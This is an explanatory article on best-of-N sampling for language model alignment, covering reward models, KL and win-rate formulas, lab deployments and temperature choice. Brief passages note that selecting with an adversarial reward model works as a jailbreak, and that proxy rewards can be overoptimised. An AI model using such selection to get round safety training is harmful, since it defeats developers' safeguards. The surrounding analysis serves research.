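# Best-of-N sampling: aligning a language model's outputs by selecting among candidates with a reward model

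## What best-of-N sampling is and where it is used

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a scorer grades each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest grade. N may be 4 or a few hundred. The method matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because the grade can represent what people want. If the scorer gives honest answers higher grades, the answers users see become more honest.

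### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the text so far, and a random draw picks the next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer y with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

π_ref(y | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × p(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

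For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and asking the same question twice means drawing from that distribution twice. This model is called the reference model and written π_ref. It generates the candidates, and selecting among them does not change it.

The temperature setting, T, controls how varied the draws are. The software divides the model's raw token scores by T before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1 would have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Near T = 0, the model picks the most likely token every time, so all N draws give the same answer and there is nothing to select. This is why *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study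 of using extra computation when answering, drew its parallel answers at a high temperature.

### Learning a scorer from comparisons

Having people write ideal answers is slow and expensive. It is much easier to have them pick the better of two answers, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model turns such comparisons into a number for each answer. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, in which every answer has a hidden quality r(x, y) and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap in quality.

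P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal quality, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A quality gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

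The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next. An answer that scores 1.6 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 0.9 on another. This does not affect best-of-N sampling, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

### The procedure

1. Take a prompt x, and fix N and the temperature.
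2. Draw N answers independently from the reference model. Together they form the candidate pool.
3. Compute a score r̂(x, y) for every candidate y.
4. Return the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random, and discard the rest.

Suppose someone asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, with N = 4. The scores here are invented.

| Candidate | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "About a week." | 0.6 |
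| 2 | "If they smell fine, eat them." | −0.8 |
| 3 | "Up to a week, peeled or not. Chill them within two hours of cooking." | 1.6 |
| 4 | "Eggs are an excellent source of protein." | −1.5 |

The procedure returns candidate 3. Its lead of 1.0 over candidate 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person comparing the two would prefer it. Selection depends only on which score is highest, not on the size of the lead, so scores of 60, 2, 61 and 1 would have given the same result.

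Each run draws new candidates and may return a different answer, so the returned answer has a probability distribution, called the best-of-N distribution, π_N. Most of the theory of best-of-N sampling concerns how far π_N is from π_ref.

Best-of-N sampling can only return an answer that the model generates. If the reference model gives a good answer 5% of the time, a pool of 16 candidates contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. If the model never gives a good answer, increasing N does not help. Researchers use the term coverage for how much probability the reference model already gives to good answers. In *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) write that parallel sampling depends on coverage and on whether the selection step picks out a correct answer when the pool contains one. The second factor depends on the scorer.

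### What can do the scoring

The score can come from a preference reward model of the kind just described, a second language model acting as judge, or an exact check such as unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right result).

A preference reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so its score is only an estimate. Researchers call this score the proxy reward, r̂, and the quality it is meant to track the true reward, r*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured one gap between the two. They had people make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether their larger reward model preferred the improved version. It did 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human judges. But the model was biased towards length, and when an edit improved the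 summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.

A language model acting as judge needs no comparison data, only a prompt that asks it to grade or check an answer. It can even be the same model that wrote the candidates. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro verify its own randomly sampled answers, and accuracy kept rising as they scaled up the procedure. The judge's grade is still a proxy for the answer's quality, and Liu and colleagues warn that bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort the optimization target.

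Selection makes such errors worse than their average size suggests. The proxy reward is r̂ = r* + error, so choosing the highest r̂ favours candidates with large positive errors as much as it favours good ones. A reward model can therefore score most answers accurately and still be wrong about the ones selected. In the egg example, a fifth candidate might read "Three weeks, as long as the shell is intact", followed by some confident storage tips, and receive a score of 2.1. It would replace the correct answer chosen from the first four, so increasing N would leave the user with a wrong answer.

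When the check is exact, so that the score r̂ equals the true reward r*, adding a candidate can raise the true reward of the selected output but cannot lower it. For example, in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight parallel attempts at each coding problem and used tests to select among them. The model essentially matched a 32-billion-parameter one on the MBPP+ benchmark and beat it on three others, using about a quarter of the memory.

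An exact check avoids the problems of a proxy only for the property it tests. A model wrote some of the tests in Malach's experiments, and such tests can be wrong, which makes them proxies again. Even when the tests are correct, a program can pass all of them and still be insecure. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) first remove candidates that fail any of a few hard checks, then rank those that pass by a weighted blend of softer scores. Pairing hard checks with a comparison of candidates raised the safety score of generated code by up to 0.28 on CWEval, a benchmark for code that is both correct and secure. When the model's first answer was already strong, the score stayed the same or fell slightly.

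No such check exists for tone, helpfulness or honesty. Most of what people mean by alignment consists of qualities like these, so best-of-N sampling for alignment nearly always relies on a proxy.

### Alignment at inference time

The standard way to align a model with a reward model is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This requires access to the weights and a lot of computation: Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter model this way. Best-of-N sampling instead uses the reward model at inference, when the model answers a prompt, and requires only samples and their scores. An outside company can therefore use it on a model available only through a paid interface, and can switch to a new reward model without retraining the language model. However, the system must generate and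 score N answers for every prompt.

Best-of-N sampling selects among the reference model's outputs without changing the model itself, so anyone who draws a single answer directly from that model gets its original behaviour.

Best-of-N sampling takes little code to implement. Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling* documents a class for it in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. The class takes a model, a tokenizer, a rule for answer length and a scoring function, and draws four samples by default. Hugging Face has since deprecated it.

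Best-of-N sampling goes by several other names. "Reranking" comes from search engines, where a second system reorders the results of a first. "Best@k" is common in work on agents. "Rejection sampling" can be confusing because statisticians use it for a procedure that accepts or rejects individual draws to reproduce a chosen distribution exactly, whereas best-of-N sampling keeps one answer from every pool, even if all the answers are poor. Pass@N, which often appears in the same charts, is a metric rather than another name for the method. It counts a problem as solved if any of the N attempts succeeds, so it gives the score that a perfect selector would reach.

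### Origin

Two OpenAI papers introduced the method to alignment research. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, mainly by reinforcement learning, and used best-of-N sampling to test how well different scores tracked summary quality. They varied N to optimize a score more or less strongly, then asked people whether the summaries improved. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts words shared with a human-written summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries at a smaller N, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting by the reward models.

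Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made selection part of the system in *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a copy trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model to those ordinary answers 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggested that selection suited web browsing because the model could visit many more sites and the reward model could judge the findings with hindsight.

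### Use in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has been the most explicit of the large laboratories about selecting among parallel samples. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes how researchers sampled many independent lines of reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and chose among the answers by majority vote, by having another model, such as a second copy of Claude, check the work, or by using a learned scoring function. With a learned scorer and computation equivalent to 256 samples, the model reached 84.8% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and accuracy kept rising beyond the limits of majority voting. At the time, Anthropic used the technique only in research and did not offer it in the released model. Newer models have scored higher, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 96.0% on GPQA's Diamond subset.

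OpenAI sells parallel sampling. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses parallel computation when it answers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells developers to switch on "pro" as a mode of the model they already use. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for the Pro version, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risks. Those separate tests seem well advised, because selection is meant to change which answers come out.

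Google's counterpart is Deep Think. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) attributes the model's abilities to reinforcement learning and "parallel thinking," in which the model tests several hypotheses at once. Google describes its successor, Gemini 3 Deep Think, in similar terms.

Descriptions such as "parallel thinking" are broad enough to cover best-of-N sampling with a learned scorer, a vote, or a final step that merges several drafts into a new text. OpenAI's multi-agent feature for GPT-5.6 uses merging, with one instance of the model coordinating several subagents and synthesizing their results. There is good evidence that laboratories ship parallel sampling, but much less evidence that a reward model picks the answer users see.

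Researchers now commonly use independent sampling as a baseline for new methods. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) describe the standard approach as drawing k outputs and taking the majority answer, or the best one when a verifier is available. They let the k agents share notes through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. Independent attempts could still do better when computation was limited or progress was hard to measure.

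Developers also select among candidates during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They sample several answers per prompt, keep the best and fine-tune the model on them. *BrowserAgent* (2025), which applied this strategy to agents that operate a web browser, describes it as widely adopted. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes with code for trying it on school mathematics problems, including a useful control, a matched run that picks its training answers at random. If the reward-selected run fails to beat the random one, either the reward model or the pool of candidate answers offers no useful signal on those problems, and the same scores would be unlikely to help at inference either.

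## Calculating how far selection moves the outputs as N grows

Selection changes how likely each answer is to reach the user. For a given N, the size of the change depends only on how the answer's reward model score ranks among the scores of all the answers the reference model might have written for that prompt. We can therefore calculate the best-of-N distribution without knowing anything about the model's internals or what the reward measures.

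### How much likelier each answer becomes

Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than y. An answer with F(y) = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the model's answers. Assume for now that the model has so many possible answers that no two candidates repeat or tie. Assume also that all N candidates come from the same distribution, which would not hold if they were sampled at several temperatures.

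Best-of-N sampling returns y when one draw produces y and the other N − 1 draws all score lower. Any of the N draws can be the one that produces y, which gives a factor of N × π_ref(y | x). The others all score lower with probability F(y)^(N−1). Multiplying the two gives the best-of-N distribution:

π_N(y | x) = N × F(y)^(N−1) × π_ref(y | x)

The factor N × F(y)^(N−1) is the density ratio, an answer's probability after selection divided by its probability before. With N = 16, the model's best answer becomes 16 times as likely, an answer at the 99th percentile 13.8 times, and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times, while a median answer becomes about 1/2,000 as likely. Selection makes answers above roughly the 83rd percentile more likely and those below it less likely. Answers above that point make up 17% of the reference model's output and 95% of what best-of-16 returns.

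Because F is never more than 1, best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model. The same cap applies to any category of answers, since it applies to every answer in the category. If the reference model gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers, best-of-64 does so at most 64 times in a million. This is true even if the reward model is badly wrong or an attacker chose it. The cap also limits the benefits, so best-of-64 can raise a 0.1% rate of correct answers to at most 6.4%.

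### How fast a rare trait spreads

A trait that the reward model always prefers comes close to that cap while it is rare. Suppose a share p of candidates have some trait, such as opening with a compliment to the user, and that these candidates always outscore the rest. The returned answer then has the trait whenever at least one candidate does, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Share of candidates with the trait | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 100 | N = 1,024 |
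|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 64.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 1.0% | 9.7% |

The trait's frequency grows almost in proportion to N at first and levels off once the pool usually contains the trait. It passes one half at about N = 0.69/p. If a habit appears in 1% of a model's ordinary outputs, someone who reads 50 of them could easily miss it, but most users would see it at N = 100.

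The formula also gives an upper limit on how common selection can make any trait, because best-of-N sampling cannot return a trait that no candidate in the pool has. If candidates with the trait get the highest score only some of the time, the trait becomes common more slowly as N grows. A trait unrelated to the score keeps its original frequency, p.

### Win rate and KL divergence

One measure of the shift is the win rate, the probability that the reward model scores the returned answer above a fresh draw from the reference model. The N candidates and the fresh draw are N + 1 samples from the same model, so each is equally likely to score highest. The fresh draw therefore wins with probability 1/(N + 1), and best-of-N sampling wins with probability N/(N + 1).

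The KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved. It is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π_N(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), with y drawn from π_N

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Substituting the density ratio turns it into log N + (N − 1) × (average of log F). The percentile F of an ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the percentile of a returned answer is the largest of N such numbers. The logarithm of that largest number averages −1/N, which gives

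KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last column of the table below shows the returned answer's average score, in standard deviations above the reference model's mean, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| N | Win rate by the proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Average score of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
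| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 | 3.25 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.0 | 4.27 |

Each doubling of N doubles the compute needed for generation and, after the first few doublings, adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. The gain in average score shrinks with each doubling. It is 0.39 standard deviations from 4 to 8 candidates, 0.20 from 512 to 1,024, and 0.16 from 30,000 to 60,000.

No other method of alignment could escape these diminishing returns. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a ceiling on the reward gain of any policy, whether it comes from selection or from training:

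gain in average reward ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

The proof requires the reference model's rewards to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Doubling the gain then takes at least four times the KL divergence. A smaller increase could be enough only if the reference model's rewards had fatter tails, so that it produced exceptional answers more often.

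The win rates in the table are based on the reward model's scores, and human judges may prefer different answers. By the formula, best-of-64 should beat an ordinary answer 98.5% of the time, but when people were the judges, WebGPT's best-of-64 answers won only 68% of the time. Some of that gap arises because people often disagree about two close answers, and the rest because the reward model ranks answers differently than people would.

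### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues, and many researchers after them, used log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. In the derivation above, we assumed that candidates never repeat, but a language model has a finite number of possible answers of any given length, and on some prompts it repeatedly gives the same one.

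One counterexample to the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the KL divergence is a model with two equally likely answers, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. Best-of-N sampling returns the worse answer only when all N draws produce it, so the better answer has probability 1 − 1/2^N. However large N becomes, this is at most double the original probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula grows without limit, and so does its error. The win rate against the reference model is also limited. Even when best-of-N sampling returns the better answer, a fresh draw from the reference model ties with it half the time, so the win rate cannot exceed 75% if a tie counts as half a win.

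| N | KL by the formula | True KL | Beirami and colleagues' estimate | N/(N + 1) | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 94.1% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 98.5% | 75.0% |

The exact distribution for a finite set of answers with distinct scores is not much harder to derive. Let F≤(y) be the share of reference answers that score no higher than y, including y itself. The best of N draws is y when all N score no higher than y, but not all of them score strictly lower:

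π_N(y | x) = F≤(y)^N − F(y)^N

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, rewrite the resulting density ratio as a sum of N terms:

π_N(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = F≤^(N−1) + F≤^(N−2) × F + … + F^(N−1)

Every term is at most 1, so the cap of N still holds. When repeats are very rare, F≤ and F are almost equal and the sum reduces to N × F^(N−1). The formula is also useful in practice because F≤ and F are shares of answers, which anyone who can sample from the model can estimate by counting, even through a paid interface that does not reveal answer probabilities.

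The error depends on how likely individual answers are. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats, which is negligible. A request for an essay easily meets this condition, since the model is very unlikely to write the same essay twice. A short factual question may not meet it. When the researchers tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 candidates. In general, the error becomes large once N is well above 1/ε, where ε is the reference model's probability of giving its top-scoring answer.

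Ties between different answers also limit how far selection can move the outputs. Suppose unit tests do the scoring, 5% of the model's programs pass, and the system breaks ties at random. Selection can make a passing program at most 20 times as likely, because at that point every returned program passes. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats, and candidates beyond the first hundred or so change almost nothing.

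Mroueh gives a second proof that shows why repeats and ties lower the KL divergence. Any distribution of scores can be produced by applying a non-decreasing function to an exponential random variable. The KL divergence between the largest of N exponentials and a single one is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. Applying the same function to both cannot increase the divergence, and lowers it if the function merges different values, as happens with repeats and ties. If scores vary continuously and each answer has its own score, no values merge and the formula is exact.

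For cases where the formula may be loose, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the answer that best-of-N sampling returns. Let ε be the reference model's probability of giving that answer, which is the product of its token probabilities at the temperature used for sampling. The estimate is

d_N(ε) = (1 − ε)^N × [log N + (N − 1) × log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + [1 − (1 − ε)^N] × log([1 − (1 − ε)^N] / ε)

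As ε approaches zero, this estimate becomes the usual formula. When N is much larger than 1/ε, it approaches log(1/ε), the limit for an answer that selection returns almost every time. A single estimate can be noisy, so it is better to average over many returned answers. The estimate never exceeds the usual formula. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that its average never falls below the true KL divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.

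The estimate is noisiest when a very good answer is also very rare. In one example, the best of five answers has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. As N grows, the second-best answer is selected more and more often, and the true KL divergence levels off near log 4, or 1.4 nats. It starts climbing again only when N approaches 10,000 and the best answer begins to appear among the candidates.

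Published comparisons that relied on the usual formula were therefore unfair to best-of-N sampling, because the formula overstated how far the method had moved the outputs from the reference model.

### How close best-of-N sampling comes to the best possible trade-off

Developers usually want a high reward without moving far from the reference model, because a small KL divergence suggests that the model has kept its other abilities. A standard way to express this is to look for the policy π that maximizes

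average reward − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where a larger λ puts more weight on reward. The solution is known exactly. It is exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ × reward) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(λ × r(x, y)) / Z

Here Z is the rescaling constant. Written in terms of π_λ, the objective is (log Z)/λ − KL(π ‖ π_λ)/λ. Only the second term depends on π, and its KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_λ, so π_λ maximizes the objective. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains a model toward this distribution. Nobody can sample from it directly, because computing Z would require scoring every possible answer.

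Exponential tilting uses the size of the rewards, while best-of-N sampling uses only their order. Suppose the reference model gives only the four answers about hard-boiled eggs, equally often, with scores of 1.6, 0.6, −0.8 and −1.5. Best-of-4 returns them 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.4% of the time, and tilting with λ = 1 returns them 67%, 24%, 6% and 3% of the time. If the scores were 61, 60, 2 and 1, the best-of-4 percentages would stay the same, but tilting would return the top two answers 73% and 27% of the time and the other two almost never.

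Human comparisons are more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is, so a sensible goal is the highest win rate at a given KL divergence, rather than the highest average reward. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy that achieves this. An answer's chance of beating a random reference answer is its percentile F, so the best policy is exponential tilting with F in place of the reward. Best-of-N sampling comes close to this optimum, with a win rate less than one percentage point lower at N = 2, where the gap is largest. By the paper's formulas, best-of-4 wins 80.0% of the time and the optimum at the same KL divergence wins 80.4%. At N = 16 the difference is about 0.01 percentage points.

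Best-of-N sampling comes close to the optimum because both reweight top answers in nearly the same way. The optimum multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λF), and best-of-N sampling multiplies it by N × F^(N−1), which equals N × exp((N − 1) × log F). When F is close to 1, log F is almost equal to F − 1, so both factors grow roughly exponentially in F. The two rules differ on low-ranked answers, but neither returns those very often.

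This result assumes that scores are continuous, with no ties, which is reasonable for long answers. It also assumes that the same reward is used to select the output and to judge the win. When the reward model is imperfect, the result holds only for the proxy win rate, which is the win rate measured by that model.

Best-of-N sampling is further from optimal when the size of the reward matters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so only the rarest answer is much good. Best-of-4 gets an average reward of 0.24 at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats, while tilting gets 0.32 at the same divergence. Best-of-4 raises the probability of the mediocre middle answer from 20% to 50%, because that answer outranks the most common one. Tilting leaves it at about 19% and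 puts the extra probability on the best answer. Best-of-N sampling does not get close to the optimum in this example until N is about 50. The paper's softened selection rule, which sometimes returns a lower-scoring candidate, gets closer at small N.

The gap is smaller when rewards follow a normal distribution. Tilting then reaches Mroueh's ceiling exactly, a gain of 2.52 standard deviations at the KL divergence of best-of-64. Best-of-64 gains 2.34 standard deviations, or 93% of that.

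Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous rewards without ties, best-of-N sampling equals exponential tilting if and only if the reward is a constant plus (N − 1)/λ times log F. Such a reward has a maximum, and scores become exponentially rarer the further they fall below it. There is no particular reason for a real reward model's scores to follow this distribution, so exact agreement would be a coincidence.

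Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and exponential tilting, divided by answer length, shrinks to zero as answers get longer. They assumed that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum of rewards for single tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, with a reward that is still a sum of local terms.

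These proofs have little bearing on the values of N that people use, because they let N grow exponentially with the length of the answer. At 0.1 nats per token, an answer of 200 tokens would need e^20 candidates, or about 485 million. In more encouraging numerical tests, Yang and colleagues generated random models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the KL divergence between the two distributions stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. But random rewards rarely resemble the three-answer example, where nearly all the value is in one rare answer.

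Mroueh gives a bound for finite N when the rewards are bounded. It includes a factor of 1/√N and a factor that grows exponentially with λ. Allowing more KL divergence requires a larger λ, so the bound does not necessarily tighten as N grows.

Best-of-N sampling can be optimal for the true win rate even with an imperfect reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove this for a well-tuned N when the reference model has good enough coverage and the reward model rarely ranks two reference answers differently from the true reward. Earlier work that called the method suboptimal measured average true reward instead of win rate. N needs tuning because the true reward can fall if N is too large.

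In most of these results, "optimal" refers to movement away from the reference model, and a method can be efficient in that sense without being efficient in computation. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N sampling with drawing answers one at a time until one passes a score threshold, which they call rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of answers pass, this takes 1/w draws on average, has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and wins with probability 1 − w/2. At the same KL divergence as best-of-16 (1.84 nats), rewind-and-repeat wins 92.0% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, but needs only about six draws on average. With an average of 16 draws, it wins 96.9% of the time, but its KL divergence rises to 2.77 nats.

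### What KL divergence fails to measure

When there are no ties, the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling depends only on N. At N = 64 it is 3.17 nats, whether the reward model gives its highest score to the politest answer or the rudest. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-N sampling with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak a model (get it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse), and an attacker who does this gets the same KL divergence as a developer using the same N.

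KL divergence is also an average, so a large change in the probability of a rare behaviour barely affects it. If a dangerous behaviour goes from 1 in a million answers to 64 in a million, those answers contribute less than 0.0003 nats to the total of 3.17. For rare harms, the cap of N and the formula for rare traits are much more informative than KL divergence.

KL divergence also misses similarity of meaning because it compares the probabilities of tokens at the same position, as Na et al. note in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. A shift from "about a week" to "roughly seven days" can add as many nats as a shift to "about a month".

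KL divergence can miss large changes in a model's outputs. Gui and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on dialogue and summarization with several alignment methods, then measured win rate, estimated KL divergence and answer length. Some models trained directly on preference pairs reached about the same win rate as a model trained to imitate best-of-8, but their answers were nearly twice as long as before training. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these large differences in length, partly because a trained model's KL divergence is hard to estimate accurately from a limited sample of long texts. Best-of-N sampling avoids the estimation problem when answers rarely repeat, because the formula gives the KL divergence directly, but the result still does not show whether the answers have become longer.

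The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. The usual KL divergence averages over the answers that selection returns. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead gives N − 1 − log N, one of several alternatives that Mroueh lists. At N = 64 this is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 in the usual direction, because selection makes most of the model's ordinary answers extremely unlikely. The larger figure is more informative for someone who wants to keep a variety of answers.

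## Choosing temperatures and composing the candidate pool

Best-of-N sampling needs candidates that differ. If a pool holds sixteen versions of "about a week", the reward model gives them nearly equal scores, and the user gets the same answer whichever one ranks first. Developers usually use the sampling temperature to make candidates differ. They can fix the sampling temperature for the whole pool or vary it between candidates. It is separate from the temperature that some selection rules apply to reward scores.

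Repeats are common even at ordinary temperatures, and a second copy of an answer that a checker has already rejected adds nothing. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) drew 128 solutions to each of 400 mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They had trained the model on preference pairs, which tends to make outputs more uniform. Between 30% and 40% of the solutions repeated one already in the pool.

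### What a higher temperature costs

Raising the temperature shifts probability towards unlikely tokens, many of which are mistakes. The risk accumulates over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, 82% of 200-token answers come out intact. At 1% per token, only 13% do. One mistake also makes the next more likely, because the model continues from what it has already written. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) simulates this process. In the simulation, the share of bad tokens stayed low as the temperature rose, then climbed steeply past a certain point.

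Slocum and colleagues measured the downside on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that they sorted by difficulty. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct answer among N candidates.

| Problems | N | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.1 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 15.6% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
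| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 21.7% |

At a temperature of 1.1, single-sample accuracy on the easy problems fell by more than a fifth, but the loss almost disappeared with 128 candidates. Accuracy on the hard problems rose five points at 1.1 and fell 27 points at 1.2, so the useful temperature range for this model was narrow.

### How often a mixed pool succeeds

A developer can also draw some candidates at a low temperature and some at a high one. Let p_k be the chance that a candidate drawn at temperature k is good, and n_k the number of candidates drawn there. The pool fails only if every candidate in it fails, so with independent draws

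P(at least one good candidate) = 1 − ∏ (1 − p_k)^(n_k)

This is also the success rate with an ideal scorer. Suppose N = 8 and users ask two questions equally often. The model answers question A correctly 30% of the time at a low temperature and 10% at a high one. The rates for question B are 1% and 10%.

| Pool | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight low | 94% | 8% | 51% |
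| Eight high | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Four of each | 84% | 37% | 61% |

The mixed pool has the best average across the two questions, though it is not the best pool for either one. The average matters because the developer must choose the pool without knowing which question will arrive. The exact split makes little difference, since the optimal one, three low-temperature and five high-temperature samples, also averages 61%.

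The example leaves out the temperatures in between. If the model answered A correctly 20% of the time and B 6% of the time at some middle temperature, eight candidates drawn there would also include a correct answer 61% of the time, averaged over A and B. Whether mixing beats a single temperature therefore depends on how quickly the success rates fall between the two temperatures.

### Why the best temperature rises with N

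For a single problem, the best temperature does not depend on N. Slocum and colleagues point out that 1 − (1 − p)^N increases with p for every N, so the temperature with the highest p is best whether the pool has one candidate or a thousand. For a set of problems, the best temperature does change with N. The averages for questions A and B show how:

| N | All low | All high | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
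| 2 | 26.5% | 19.0% | 24.0% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 57.0% | 60.6% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |

With two candidates, the low temperature works better because only question A has much chance of a correct answer. With 64, the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer to A at either temperature, so the choice depends only on B, which requires the high temperature.

The hard GSM8K problems followed this pattern. A temperature of 1.1 did slightly worse than 1.0 with 16 candidates and better with 64. A higher temperature helps when it raises the lowest success rates, even at the expense of the highest. Slocum and colleagues attribute the gain to Jensen's inequality, arguing that a higher temperature helps by making success rates more variable. But at a given mean success rate, more variation lowers the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N, because that curve flattens as p grows.

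### One tuned temperature against the best mixture

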